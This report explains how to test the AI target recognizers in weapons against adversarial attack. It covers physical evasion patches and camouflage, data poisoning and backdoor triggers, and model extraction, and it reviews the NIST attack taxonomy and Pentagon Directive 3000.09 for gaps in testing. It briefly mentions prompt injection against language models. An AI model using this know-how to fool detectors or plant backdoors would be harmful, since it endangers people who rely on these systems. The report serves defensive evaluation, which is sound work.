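# Defense guidance on testing AI-enabled weapons against adversarial attack

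## Why ordinary testing does not show how a weapon's AI holds up under attack

An AI-enabled weapon uses machine learning to help detect, identify, select, track or engage targets. Machine-learning software gets its behavior from example data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote, which gives an opponent a new way to attack it. In an adversarial attack, an opponent deliberately manipulates a model's inputs, training data or software to make it fail or leak information. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when an opponent is trying to make it fail. Armed forces have long tested weapons against countermeasures, meaning any enemy action that aims to defeat a weapon, such as jamming, spoofing or decoys. Adversarial attacks on a weapon's AI are a recent kind of countermeasure.

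The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025), the British Ministry of Defence and NATO have all published guidance relevant to the problem, and the US standards agency has published a list of attacks. To judge these documents, readers need some background on how such software fails, what a test can prove about it, and how binding official documents are.

### A target recognizer and a printed pattern

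A hypothetical munition, a small drone, circles over an area, looks down through a camera and dives on military vehicles. To build its target recognizer, the developers collected thousands of overhead photographs, marked the vehicles in each one, and ran a training procedure that adjusted the model's internal numbers, called parameters, whenever its output was wrong. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), and they generally have no straightforward interpretation, so an engineer cannot read through them for mistakes as one would read a program.

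*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of target recognition in radar images, divides recognition into detection, which locates candidate regions in a large image, and classification, which assigns each candidate a category. Some camera-based models do both in one pass. Either way, the model gives each candidate a confidence score, and the invented munition's guidance software steers only toward candidates whose score exceeds a threshold. An enemy can therefore protect a target by pushing its score below the threshold, without shooting down the munition or blinding its camera.

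Woo and Lee (2026) did roughly this to a civilian car detector in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They trained YOLOv3, an older but common model, on overhead images of cars. A program then pasted a trial pattern onto the roofs of cars in photographs, checked the detector's score, changed the colors to lower that score, and repeated the process. It also penalized colors that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt jumps between neighboring pixels.

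Woo and Lee measured the damage in mean average precision, a standard score that rises as the detector finds more real vehicles, falls with false alarms and has a maximum of 100%. The detector scored 56% on clean images. Simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light brought the score down to 34%, a random pattern on the roof brought it down to 20%, and the composed pattern in the same spot brought it down to 6%. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the design, but by these figures covering the roof accounts for 36 of the 50 lost points. The design had a clearer effect on the detector's confidence, which fell by 29% with the random pattern and 73% with the composed one.

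In outdoor tests, with the pattern on sheets of paper on or around three cars and cameras about 40 and 60 meters up, the detector's average confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the light, setting and placement. Strips laid around the car had reduced confidence most in simulation, but the roof pattern reduced it more outdoors, so a tester who relied on the simulation would have prepared for the weaker attack.

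There are good reasons to doubt that an enemy would do as well against a real munition. Woo and Lee gave their attacker full knowledge of the model and describe the result as an upper bound. Published studies also tend to overstate how well attacks work. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), they often present isolated successes or purely digital tests, while real-world effect varies with pose, lighting and scale. But an attacker does not need full knowledge of the model. The review *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (2025) describes a method in which the attacker trains a stand-in that imitates how the detector scores a camouflaged vehicle, then searches for the camouflage that scores lowest on the stand-in. Other methods in the review produce mosaic-like vehicle textures without the detector's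 parameters.

Russian forces in Ukraine are already using a cruder method, painting vehicles in patterns that resemble the dazzle camouflage of the First World War. *Zebra Trucks*, Chapple's report for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, says the paint may hide the vehicles from Ukrainian drones. AI experts told Chapple that any vivid pattern would work only for a short time. Test results also go out of date, because both the paint and the model keep changing.

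Fog and worn parts make munitions miss too, and testers have known how to deal with them for decades. With enough samples, an engineer can estimate how fast a bearing wears out. Fog occurs with some frequency at a given place and season, and that frequency doesn't depend on the model's parameters or on whether fog caused a miss before. An enemy, however, can study the weapon, find the condition in which it does worst, and deliberately create that condition wherever it is useful. Putting patterns on vehicles is only one way to do this. Other methods corrupt the training data or the software, and the US standards agency's list sorts the different kinds of attack into classes.

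### What 299 successes prove

If testers run the munition against vehicles in 299 independent trials and it never fails, they have shown at least 99% reliability at 95% confidence. A munition with true reliability R has a probability of R^n of succeeding n times in a row, and testers who want 95% confidence need that probability to be below 5%. Since 0.99^299 is about 0.0495, 299 is the smallest number of trials that meets this requirement for 99% reliability. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, gives the general formula as n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the confidence level, and calculates that showing 95% reliability at 95% confidence takes 59 trials without a failure.

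The result holds only for conditions like those the testers sampled. Reliability engineers know this, and iTeh's *Standard Guide for Reliability Demonstration Testing* addresses how reliable a product is "under stated conditions". If all 299 trials took place on a range where nobody was trying to fool the camera, they support no claim about how the weapon would perform against an enemy trying to do so.

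How much difference that makes depends on numbers that nobody outside a classified program is likely to have, so the ones below are illustrative. Let an enemy act in 30% of encounters and cause a failure in half of them, and let the munition fail 1% of the time otherwise. The overall failure rate is

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.007 + 0.15 = 0.157,

or 15.7%, for a weapon that testers had certified at 99% reliable. More tests of the same kind barely help. With about 3,000 clean trials instead of 299, the testers could show a failure rate of 0.1% without an enemy, and the total would still be just over 15%. Nor is the 30% a constant. An enemy who finds that the trick works will use it more often, and if every vehicle carries the pattern the munition fails half the time.

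The formula also assumes that failures are independent, which is less likely to hold under attack. Suppose a unit fires two of these munitions at the same vehicle. If their failures were unrelated, both would miss about 2.5% of the time (0.157 squared). But both munitions run the same model, so a pattern that defeats one will probably defeat the other, in which case both miss about 15% of the time. The pattern may also work across targets. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that a camouflage optimized for an SUV remained effective on a sports car and a minibus. On 1:18 scale models, the camouflage had an attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve their aim) of 66% to 73% against three groups of detectors. Scale models are very different from a tank in a tree line, so the percentages matter less here than the finding that one design worked on several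 vehicles.

Including attacks among the 299 trials would greatly improve the test, but the result would hold only for the attacks the testers had thought of, mixed in the proportions they had chosen. To interpret it, a reader would need the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. A random sample estimates average performance over a range of conditions, whereas an attacker looks for the conditions in which the system performs worst. The Department of Defense guidebook defines robustness as the ability to avoid "unacceptably poor performance regardless of inputs or mission context", and warns that models tend to perform poorly in the worst case unless their developers explicitly train them for robustness.

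The guidebook also acknowledges that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, for reasons that include the models' sensitivity to small changes in input, their opacity, and their complex dependence on training data. In *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, an Institute for Defense Analyses briefing on the guidebook, Jordan and Sparrow (2025) ask whether testers can characterize worst-case performance well enough to support certification, but they do not answer the question.

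### Who tests, and against what

Several groups test a US weapon before troops receive it, starting with the contractor. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and check the system against its technical requirements. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) reports that the Air Force Test Center does this work for Air Force munitions. Operational testing has typical users operate the weapon in realistic conditions, to judge whether it works for its mission. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the operational test office) oversees operational and live-fire testing.

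*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) describes why this sequence suits machine learning poorly. The three kinds of testing differ in aims, realism, and the organizations that run them, so their results are hard to combine. Contractors often hold the training data, and the government may have no right to see it. A traditional system can go through the phases once, in order, but a learned model changes whenever its developers retrain it, and the earlier results then describe a model that is no longer in the weapon.

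Verification and validation apply across these phases. Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation checks that it meets its users' needs. For the invented munition, verification might mean confirming that the recognizer finds a truck from 500 meters up in daylight. If the requirement does not cover enemies painting their trucks, the munition can fully pass verification and still be useless within a month of reaching the front. Validation should catch this, since users need to hit an enemy's vehicles, but only if the trial designers give the opposing side paint, time and some knowledge of the weapon. The wording of requirements and test plans is therefore important, and in the Pentagon it comes from a hierarchy of documents.

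### What the documents commit an office to

The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), an instruction about the department's own paperwork, sets out that hierarchy. It lists five types of official document, called "issuances", and guidebooks are not among them. The three types that matter here are directives, instructions and manuals. The other two are temporary memorandums, which normally last no more than two years, and instructions for the headquarters' own administration.

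| Document | What it contains | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Policy, responsibilities and delegations of authority; no procedures | As a rule the Secretary or Deputy Secretary |
| Instruction | Policy and responsibilities in one functional area; may add general procedures | The senior official for that area |
| Manual | Procedures for carrying out directives and instructions | That official, a principal deputy or certain other senior officials |
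| Guidebook | Methods and advice for practitioners | The office that writes it |

According to Jordan and Sparrow, Department of Defense instructions and manuals set out what the department requires, and guidebooks explain how to do it. A guidebook is therefore not binding by itself, though a contract or a manual can make parts of it compulsory. The purpose statement of the department's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), Manual 5000.101 on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, cites two directives for the manual's authority and one instruction for its policy, and says that the manual provides procedures.

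How binding a provision is depends largely on its verb. The Department of War's *DoW Issuance Style Guide* (2025) defines these verbs for drafters. "Must" marks a mandatory action, and "will" marks an action that the department requires now or in the future. "Should" is stronger than in everyday English, since the office has to act unless it has a justifiable reason not to. "May" and "can" leave the choice to the office. These definitions apply to issuances written under the guide. Earlier documents followed earlier rules, and British and NATO texts have their own conventions.

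The Department of War guide also advises drafters to avoid the word "ensure", where possible, for responsibilities that nobody can measure. If a director "will ensure" that commanders report on time, success depends on the commanders, not the director. An order to "ensure robustness" has the same weakness.

### The five checks

Five questions, applied to each guidance document, help to separate a working requirement from a statement of intent. Directives contain no procedures, so a directive alone cannot cover all five, and it matters whether a lower-level manual covers the rest.

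1. Does it bind a named office? A sentence such as "systems should resist attack" leaves nobody answerable when one does not. The office also has to fall under the document's authority, which rules out most guidebooks at the start.

2. Does it name the threat? "Robust" can mean robust to dust. A program manager who is short of money and time can meet a general robustness requirement with rain, glare and vibration, all of which are worth testing, and never face anyone who is trying to fool the recognizer. The document has to mention deliberate manipulation, and preferably require a threat model.

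3. Does it prescribe a test? Asking a program to "consider" adversarial attack can produce a paragraph in a plan. Asking for a red team, a group that plays the enemy and tries to make the system fail, produces evidence, provided that the document also settles what the red team may know and touch.

4. Does it set a pass mark? If a painted pattern defeats the munition in 40% of attempts, somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, and without a mark from before the test the decision tends to follow the schedule. Almost none of the documents gives a number.

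5. Does it stop a system that fails? A bad result may oblige an office to halt fielding, or to fix the fault and test again, or merely to write the result down. It also matters who can waive the consequence, because a commander with an urgent need and a munition that works on most days will ask for a waiver.

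## The NIST list of attacks on machine learning

A requirement to test a weapon against "adversarial attack" means little until somebody lists the attacks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the US Department of Commerce, does this in its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2). The report sorts known attacks into a taxonomy, defines the terms, and reviews how well the defenses work.

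Oprea and Vassilev (2023) released the first draft in March 2023, and NIST published the first final edition in January 2024. The second edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), followed in March 2025 and is still the latest final version. NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on November 9 and is accepting comments until December 18. The draft focuses on attacks on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It also uses "SI", for superintelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". An executive order of September 29, 2026 directed federal agencies to make that change, though Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that it leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

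### How the taxonomy sorts an attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goal, access and knowledge.

Predictive systems sort or score an input, while generative systems produce new text, images or other content. The hypothetical munition's target recognizer is predictive because it assigns categories and confidence scores to an image. During the training stage, an attacker can tamper with the recognizer's data, parameters or code. During the deployment stage, the attacker manipulates the finished model's inputs or studies its outputs.

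The taxonomy lists three goals for attacks on predictive systems. An availability breakdown denies users timely and reliable service, an integrity violation makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants, and a privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its training data. An enemy could cause an availability breakdown by making the recognizer fail on every target, or an integrity violation by making it miss only his own tanks. Availability breakdowns also include attacks that slow a model down, which could matter for a munition that has only seconds to find a truck.

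For access, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities, one of which ("label limit") is really a restriction on the attacker.

| Capability | What it would mean for the munition |
|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker adds or alters some of the photographs used in training |
| Label limit | The attacker can supply photographs but cannot choose their labels |
| Model control | The attacker alters the model's parameters, for example at a supplier |
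| Source code control | The attacker alters the training software or an open-source library in it |
| Testing data control | The attacker changes what the camera sees, for example by painting a truck |
| Query access | The attacker submits images to the model and reads its outputs |

Defense readers can easily misread "testing data". In machine learning it means any input the model receives after training, so an enemy can have testing data control without access to a test range.

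An attacker's knowledge of the system can be white-box (full), gray-box (partial) or black-box (little or none beyond the model's outputs). Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and say that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test systems against worst-case adversaries. An enemy's knowledge of a weapon will probably grow during a war. Some munitions land without exploding, and an enemy who recovers one may learn a lot about a model that was previously a black box. A threat model that assumes a black-box attacker therefore needs to include an estimate of how long that assumption will hold.

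### Evasion, poisoning, privacy and misuse

In an evasion attack, the attacker modifies an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong answer. The printed roof pattern that Woo and Lee tried on cars is an example. The attack is untargeted if any wrong answer serves the attacker's purpose, and targeted if the attacker chooses a specific one. For the munition, an untargeted attack might make the recognizer miss a tank, and a targeted one might make it report a bus as a tank. A requirement that counts only missed targets would therefore leave out false reports, which could kill civilians.

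Most of the evasion research that Vassilev and colleagues review uses optimization, the repeated automatic adjustment that produced Woo and Lee's pattern. The real attackers they describe used much simpler methods. In a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimization. ID.me, an identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, some by people wearing masks. Russia's striped trucks are closer to these improvised methods than to Woo and Lee's computed pattern. A red team should test simple disguises such as mud, tarpaulins and branches as well as optimized patterns.

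Poisoning attacks interfere with training. Availability poisoning degrades a model's overall performance, and developers can usually detect it from ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output on a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning trains the model to respond wrongly whenever a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears. Trials without the trigger are nearly useless for detecting a backdoor. A recognizer could find all 299 vehicles in a reliability demonstration and still miss any vehicle with a certain marking, because none of the 299 would carry the marking unless the testers already knew about it.

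Inspecting the model is not a reliable way to find a backdoor. Most backdoor defenses were designed for image classifiers with fixed triggers. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a result that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For instance, if every photographed truck from one enemy brigade has a white stripe, the model may learn to rely on the stripe without any sabotage. The taxonomy's advice on targeted poisoning includes controlling who can access the training data and recording where it came from. A requirement on poisoning therefore has to cover the contractor's data and suppliers, as well as trials of the finished weapon.

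Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that poisoning is hard to carry out in practice, because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases they document include Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the VirusTotal malware service, all of which kept learning from new data that outsiders could supply. A recognizer that developers retrain on combat footage would have a similar weakness, since the enemy decides what its vehicles look like in that footage.

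Privacy attacks extract information about a model or its training data. Some reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, some reconstruct records, and some infer general properties of the data set. The worry for civilian systems is often that medical or personal records will be exposed, while for the munition it would be that the photographs could reveal information about the intelligence services that took them. Model extraction recovers details of the model itself, often as a step toward a stronger evasion attack. According to research that Vassilev and colleagues cite, an attacker cannot extract a model exactly by querying it, but a rough copy may be enough to prepare an evasion attack.

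In a misuse attack, the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on a system's outputs, for example by tricking a chatbot into giving forbidden instructions. The taxonomy limits this class to generative systems, so it does not apply to the recognizer. It would apply if a military added a language model to its strike-planning software. That model would also be exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads.

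### What the defenses can and cannot do

Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly published defenses against evasion after testing them only against weak attackers, and that others have then broken those defenses. One pair of researchers bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another team defeated 13 defenses with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the particular defense. A requirement to test against "known attacks" would repeat the mistake of testing against weak attackers. A better requirement would be to give the red team a description of the weapon's defenses and time to work against them.

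Three kinds of defense have held up better:

- Adversarial training adds attacked examples, with correct labels, to the training data. It is expensive and usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs.
- Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer. This gives a mathematical guarantee against changes up to a certain size, but only for some inputs, and a painted roof probably changes the image by more than the guarantee covers.
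- Formal verification uses proof techniques to check that no change within set limits can alter the output. It is costly and does not yet scale to large models.

Detecting attacks as they happen would let a munition abort, but Vassilev and colleagues report a proof that detecting attacked inputs is as hard as classifying them correctly. They also warn that a model compressed to run on small hardware, as a munition's model may well have to be, inherits the original's weaknesses and can gain new ones. Tests on the laboratory version therefore do not establish how the fielded version will behave.

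A further limit is the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Systems that developers optimize for accuracy alone tend to be less robust to attack, and systems optimized for robustness may be less accurate. To see what this does to a test requirement, take the munition from the earlier calculation, which failed 1% of the time without interference and 50% of the time under attack. Suppose that adversarial training produces a hardened version that fails 4% of the time without interference and 20% under attack. These figures are illustrative too. If the enemy attacks in a share p of encounters, the two versions fail equally often when

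0.01(1 − p) + 0.5p = 0.04(1 − p) + 0.2p,

which gives p = 1/11, or about 9%. If the enemy attacks more often than that, the hardened version is the better weapon. At 30% it fails in 8.8% of encounters, against 15.7% for the original. But its chance of getting through 299 clean trials without a miss is 0.96^299, or about 1 in 200,000. A program that demands 99% reliability on a clean range would almost certainly reject it, and a contractor who knows this has good reason to leave the hardening out.

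Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring both a model's accuracy and its robustness to attack, and plotting one against the other. Buyers can then discard any version that is worse than another on one measure and no better on the other. For a weapon, the choice among the remaining versions depends on how often the enemy is likely to attack the model.

Bids are also hard to compare. According to Vassilev and colleagues, research results in this field are routinely incomparable because reliable benchmarks are lacking and studies make different assumptions. Two contractors could both report an attack success rate of 10% after facing very different attackers, so a requirement has to specify the threat model before it sets a maximum rate. Results also become outdated as models and attackers' methods change. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, extending Kurt Gödel's logic to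 AI, that supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. For a weapon, that would mean repeating the attack tests.

### A voluntary document

NIST presents its report as voluntary guidance that sets no legal standard and does not supersede existing rules. Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend a tolerable level of risk because it depends on the application. That is reasonable for a document that covers spam filters and medical records as well as cameras, but it leaves a weapons program without a threshold for passing a test.

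The report meets only the second of the five checks, naming the threat. It doesn't bind any office, set a pass mark or block any system. On the third check, it advises researchers to try to break their own defenses but gives no test procedure with a sample size or set-up. The benchmarks in its section on vulnerabilities are mostly for language models and agents, and none is for target recognition. A defense contract or manual that adopted the taxonomy would have to supply its own test and pass mark.

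In slides on the 2025 edition, Vassilev nevertheless calls the document a "standard" and expects its new index to help industry build products that check compliance. The index numbers each attack, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion, and a contract could cite these numbers. Without a test procedure, though, compliance could mean only that a developer has considered each numbered attack. Some attacks also have more than one number. Model poisoning, for example, has three because the index lists it under availability, integrity and supply chain. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) criticizes the taxonomy as complex and overlapping, which makes it less useful to practitioners, and adds attacks that it omits, including code injection.

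### Other lists, and what none of this covers

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, maintains a catalogue of attacks called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). It is more concrete than the NIST taxonomy because it includes individual techniques and case studies. A test planner could use NIST's classes to check for gaps and ATLAS to see how particular attacks unfolded. But the ATLAS cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe all come from computer security, so they offer little guidance on cameras and radars. Researchers staged the evasion cases against malware detectors and an email filter, while the poisoning of VirusTotal was a real incident.

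Britain's National Cyber Security Centre lists seven classes of attack, including attacks on the hardware that runs a model, according to dig.watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*. NIST has no separate class for hardware attacks, though it mentions some hardware methods under model extraction. A separate class is useful for weapons because an enemy can recover their hardware from the battlefield.

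The NIST taxonomy's largest gap for weapons is in the countermeasures that armies already know. The taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leaves conventional cyberattacks to other taxonomies. It mentions radar and infrared images only in a brief list of image types, and its index and glossary have no entries for decoys or jamming. A jammer can corrupt a radar's signal before the recognizer receives it. An inflatable tank may fool the recognizer for the same reason it fools a human observer, which is that it looks like a tank. The taxonomy covers paint but probably not smoke screens, although either can make a munition miss.

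Testers who divide the work along these lines can miss combined attacks. Suppose the munition carried both a radar and a camera. Vassilev and colleagues warn that extra sensors do not automatically make a model more robust, since an attack on one kind of input can succeed even when the others are intact. An enemy could also jam the radar and paint the truck at the same time. An electronic-warfare team testing only the jamming would see the camera still find unpainted trucks, and an AI red team testing only the paint would see the radar still find painted ones.

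## US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in January 2023. Like other directives, it leaves procedures to lower-level documents. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so programs still have the 2023 text to work from.

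### Which weapons it covers

The directive applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, an autonomous system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. The invented munition could be either. If its operator sends it to an area and the recognizer finds the trucks, it is autonomous. If the operator selects a truck on a screen and the recognizer only keeps the munition pointed at it during the dive, it is semi-autonomous.

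The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) criticizes the department for not making clear how tightly bounded such a group must be. The glossary partly answers this by ruling out general classes of targets and particular models of tank, but it does not resolve Just Security's example of a drone swarm that finds the formation scattered and would have to search for the tanks one by one.

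A painted roof can defeat the target recognizer of an autonomous or a semi-autonomous weapon, and the directive's design and testing requirements apply to both. The classification mainly determines whether senior officials must approve the weapon.

### Where the enemy appears in the text

The general policy, in paragraph 1.2.a, says that verification, validation, testing, training and doctrine must together provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". A test planner who took "adaptive" seriously would give a red team several rounds, so that after the munition ignored one pattern the team could try another, instead of relying on a fixed row of decoys. "Realistic and practicable" limits what testers have to prepare for. It might excuse a program from defending against an attacker who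 holds the model's parameters, if nobody thinks the enemy can get them. It could not excuse a program from testing against painted trucks, which Russian forces already use in Ukraine.

The glossary defines a failure as a loss of intended functionality, or an inability to perform as intended. Its list of causes includes cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and "other enemy countermeasures or actions". A recognizer that misses a truck because the enemy painted it has therefore failed under this definition.

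In 2023 the department narrowed the effect of this definition by adding a sentence that defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. An unintended engagement is a use of force against something that nobody meant to hit. If paint makes the munition fly past a tank, no unintended engagement occurs, and the duty to minimize failures barely applies until misses become so common that the mission suffers. If a pattern makes a bus look like a tank, the duty applies in full. Both are evasion attacks, but the directive treats the one that misdirects the weapon much more strictly than the one that hides the target.

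Paragraph 2.9.b.4 does not have this limit, and it is the only clause that uses the term "adversarial attacks". It requires the secretaries of the military departments, the commander of US Special Operations Command and the directors of the defense agencies to design AI-equipped weapons to use "robust AI", so that the weapons are resilient in real-world settings and "against adversarial attacks and spoofing". The glossary refers readers to the department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway for the meaning of "robust AI". The clause does well on two of the five checks, binding a named office and naming the threat, but it has no threat model and it concerns design.

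### A design duty without a matching test

Section 3 of the directive requires rigorous developmental and operational testing of AI-equipped weapons to verify and validate that the AI is "robust according to design requirements". The services must therefore design for resilience to attack, while the department's testers check the AI against the requirements each program sets.

Two programs buying the same munition could set different requirements. One might require the recognizer to find a truck from 500 meters up in daylight, rain and light fog. The other might add that the recognizer must still find at least 80% of trucks painted by a red team that has had two weeks and 10,000 queries to the model. Testers on the second program would have an attack to stage and a figure to compare the result with. Testers on the first could fly the munition in rain and fog and correctly report that the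 AI is robust according to its design requirements, without testing it against any attack.

The neighboring clause on cyber testing is stricter. It requires repeated cyber tests, under a named instruction, to verify that the weapon is resilient and survivable in contested cyberspace, and it does not refer back to the program's own requirements. But a cyber team looks for ways into the munition's software and radio link, and would have no particular reason to test whether paint on a target could fool the weapon.

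One good reply to this criticism is that the adaptive-adversary clause fills the gap. Section 3 opens with the same aim, that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, and testers can hardly gain confidence about that unless someone plays the adversary. A program with no attack requirement would still have to face an opponent in its trials. This is correct, but the clause concerns the whole weapon and countermeasures in general. A trial with jammers and inflatable tanks would arguably satisfy it without anyone trying to fool the model by other means. The phrase "as anticipated" is also weak, because a munition that misses half of all painted trucks has functioned as anticipated if the program's own analysis predicted that it would.

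Another reply is that the duty in paragraph 2.9.b.4 is itself a design requirement, so every program has an attack requirement whether or not it wrote one. This may be the natural reading for a lawyer, but it gives an engineer very little, because the duty doesn't specify which attacks the weapon must resist, who carries them out, or how often it must resist them. A contractor could stage one weak attack, show that the munition survived it, and claim resilience.

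Directive 3000.09 requires the services to carry out appropriate testing even if a weapon lacks a Key Performance Parameter (a top-level requirement) for survivability. This provision does not specify what result testers should look for. Officials can therefore cite the directive as authority for an attack test, but those short of time can comply without running one.

### Who has to set the standards

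Three Pentagon offices share responsibility for making these clauses measurable. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees standards and metrics for developmental testing, with particular attention to unintended engagements and interference by unauthorized parties. The operational test office oversees the development of realistic standards for operational testing. The chief digital and AI officer (CDAO) issues guidance on testing AI in weapons.

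The directive oddly separates AI from a weapon's other elements. The research under secretary oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements. For AI, the research under secretary and the CDAO work together on concrete, testable requirements for implementing the department's ethical principles and its Responsible AI Pathway. Engineers working on a fuze or rotor therefore get requirements for that part, while those working on the recognizer get requirements that someone must first derive from principles. Whether those requirements cover adversarial attack depends largely on the Pathway.

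Directive 3000.09 comes closest to setting a pass mark in paragraph 2.3.b, which mentions "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The phrase appears in a sentence about research priorities, alongside the development of new test methods. Read strictly, the thresholds are a goal of the department's research program. The directive gives no figure or deadline, does not require any program to meet the thresholds once they exist, and does not connect them to enemy action. Without a threat model, a 99% reliability threshold would let a munition pass after 299 trials without a failure, even if none of them included an adversarial attack.

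The operational test office also judges results, but only for weapons under its oversight. It evaluates whether they have met standards for rigorous testing, "including potential adversary action", and approves operational test plans for major programs and others that it designates. A cheap munition that a service buys quickly may fall outside that oversight. The test duties in Section 3 would still apply, but the service that wants the weapon would probably also decide whether the testing was good enough.

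### Senior review and its exemptions

Autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review unless they are exempt. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second-ranking US military officer) must all approve the weapon. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research.

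At the development stage, reviewers verify that the program plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". The testing must be sufficient given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or interference by unauthorized parties. A munition that might hit a bus should therefore get more rigorous tests than a device that might disable a radio. This makes sense, but reviewers must decide what "sufficient" means for each weapon.

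The directive's wording on adversarial attack is loose at the fielding stage. Reviewers must verify that testing has demonstrated the system can be reprogrammed quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, but on adversary actions they must verify only that testing has assessed the weapon's performance. A red-team test in which the munition missed nine out of ten painted trucks would satisfy the wording of that clause. The reviewers would presumably refuse approval anyway, and the directive's flow chart then leads to a box that reads "Do not develop or field the system". So the reviewers can stop a weapon, which is the last of the five checks, but the decision depends on their judgment, and no test result triggers it automatically.

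The exemptions depend on how a weapon will be used:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at equipment;
- operator-supervised systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, also against equipment only;
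- autonomous systems that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, to equipment.

None of the exemptions from senior review depends on how easily an enemy could fool the weapon. A base-defense gun has seconds to react, and its supervisor has little time to notice that something is wrong, which might make it an attractive target for spoofing. It is exempt because the alternative may be losing the base. The exemption may well be right, but it means these weapons rely entirely on the ordinary test process to reveal such weaknesses.

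The service that develops a weapon has to submit it for review, so that service in effect makes the first judgment on whether an exemption applies. The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which the 2023 directive created, advises services on request. Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, described the group as a clearing house for developers unsure whether their systems need review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A department spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on reviews of particular weapons.

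Outsiders know very little about how reviewers treat adversarial attack. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, a Defense Department spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

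### When the enemy changes its methods

Under the 2023 text, a modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review before development and again before fielding if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those the reviewers approved. The expected countermeasures are therefore part of what the reviewers approve. A careful service would have to write them down, and the list would be a good start on a threat model.

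But the rule applies to modified weapons. If the enemy starts painting its trucks and the munition is unchanged, the munition is not a variant, so the text does not clearly call for a new review. The service, with the research under secretary and the operational test office, must still monitor for changes in the design or the operational environment that require more testing, so that the weapon continues to "resist interference by unauthorized parties". It is doubtful that painting a truck counts as such interference, since the phrase sounds more like hacking.

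If the service then retrains the recognizer on images of painted trucks, someone has to decide whether the algorithm has changed substantially. Updates after initial operational testing need new verification and testing to confirm that "critical safety features" have not degraded. It is unclear whether resistance to attack counts as one. A retrained model could handle the new paint and keep every safety feature but have a new weakness that nobody looked for. The department also requires tests to show that the algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Fast retraining is probably the best answer to an enemy who keeps repainting, but it leaves less time to test each version against attack and gives the enemy more chances to influence the training images.

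### The waiver for urgent need

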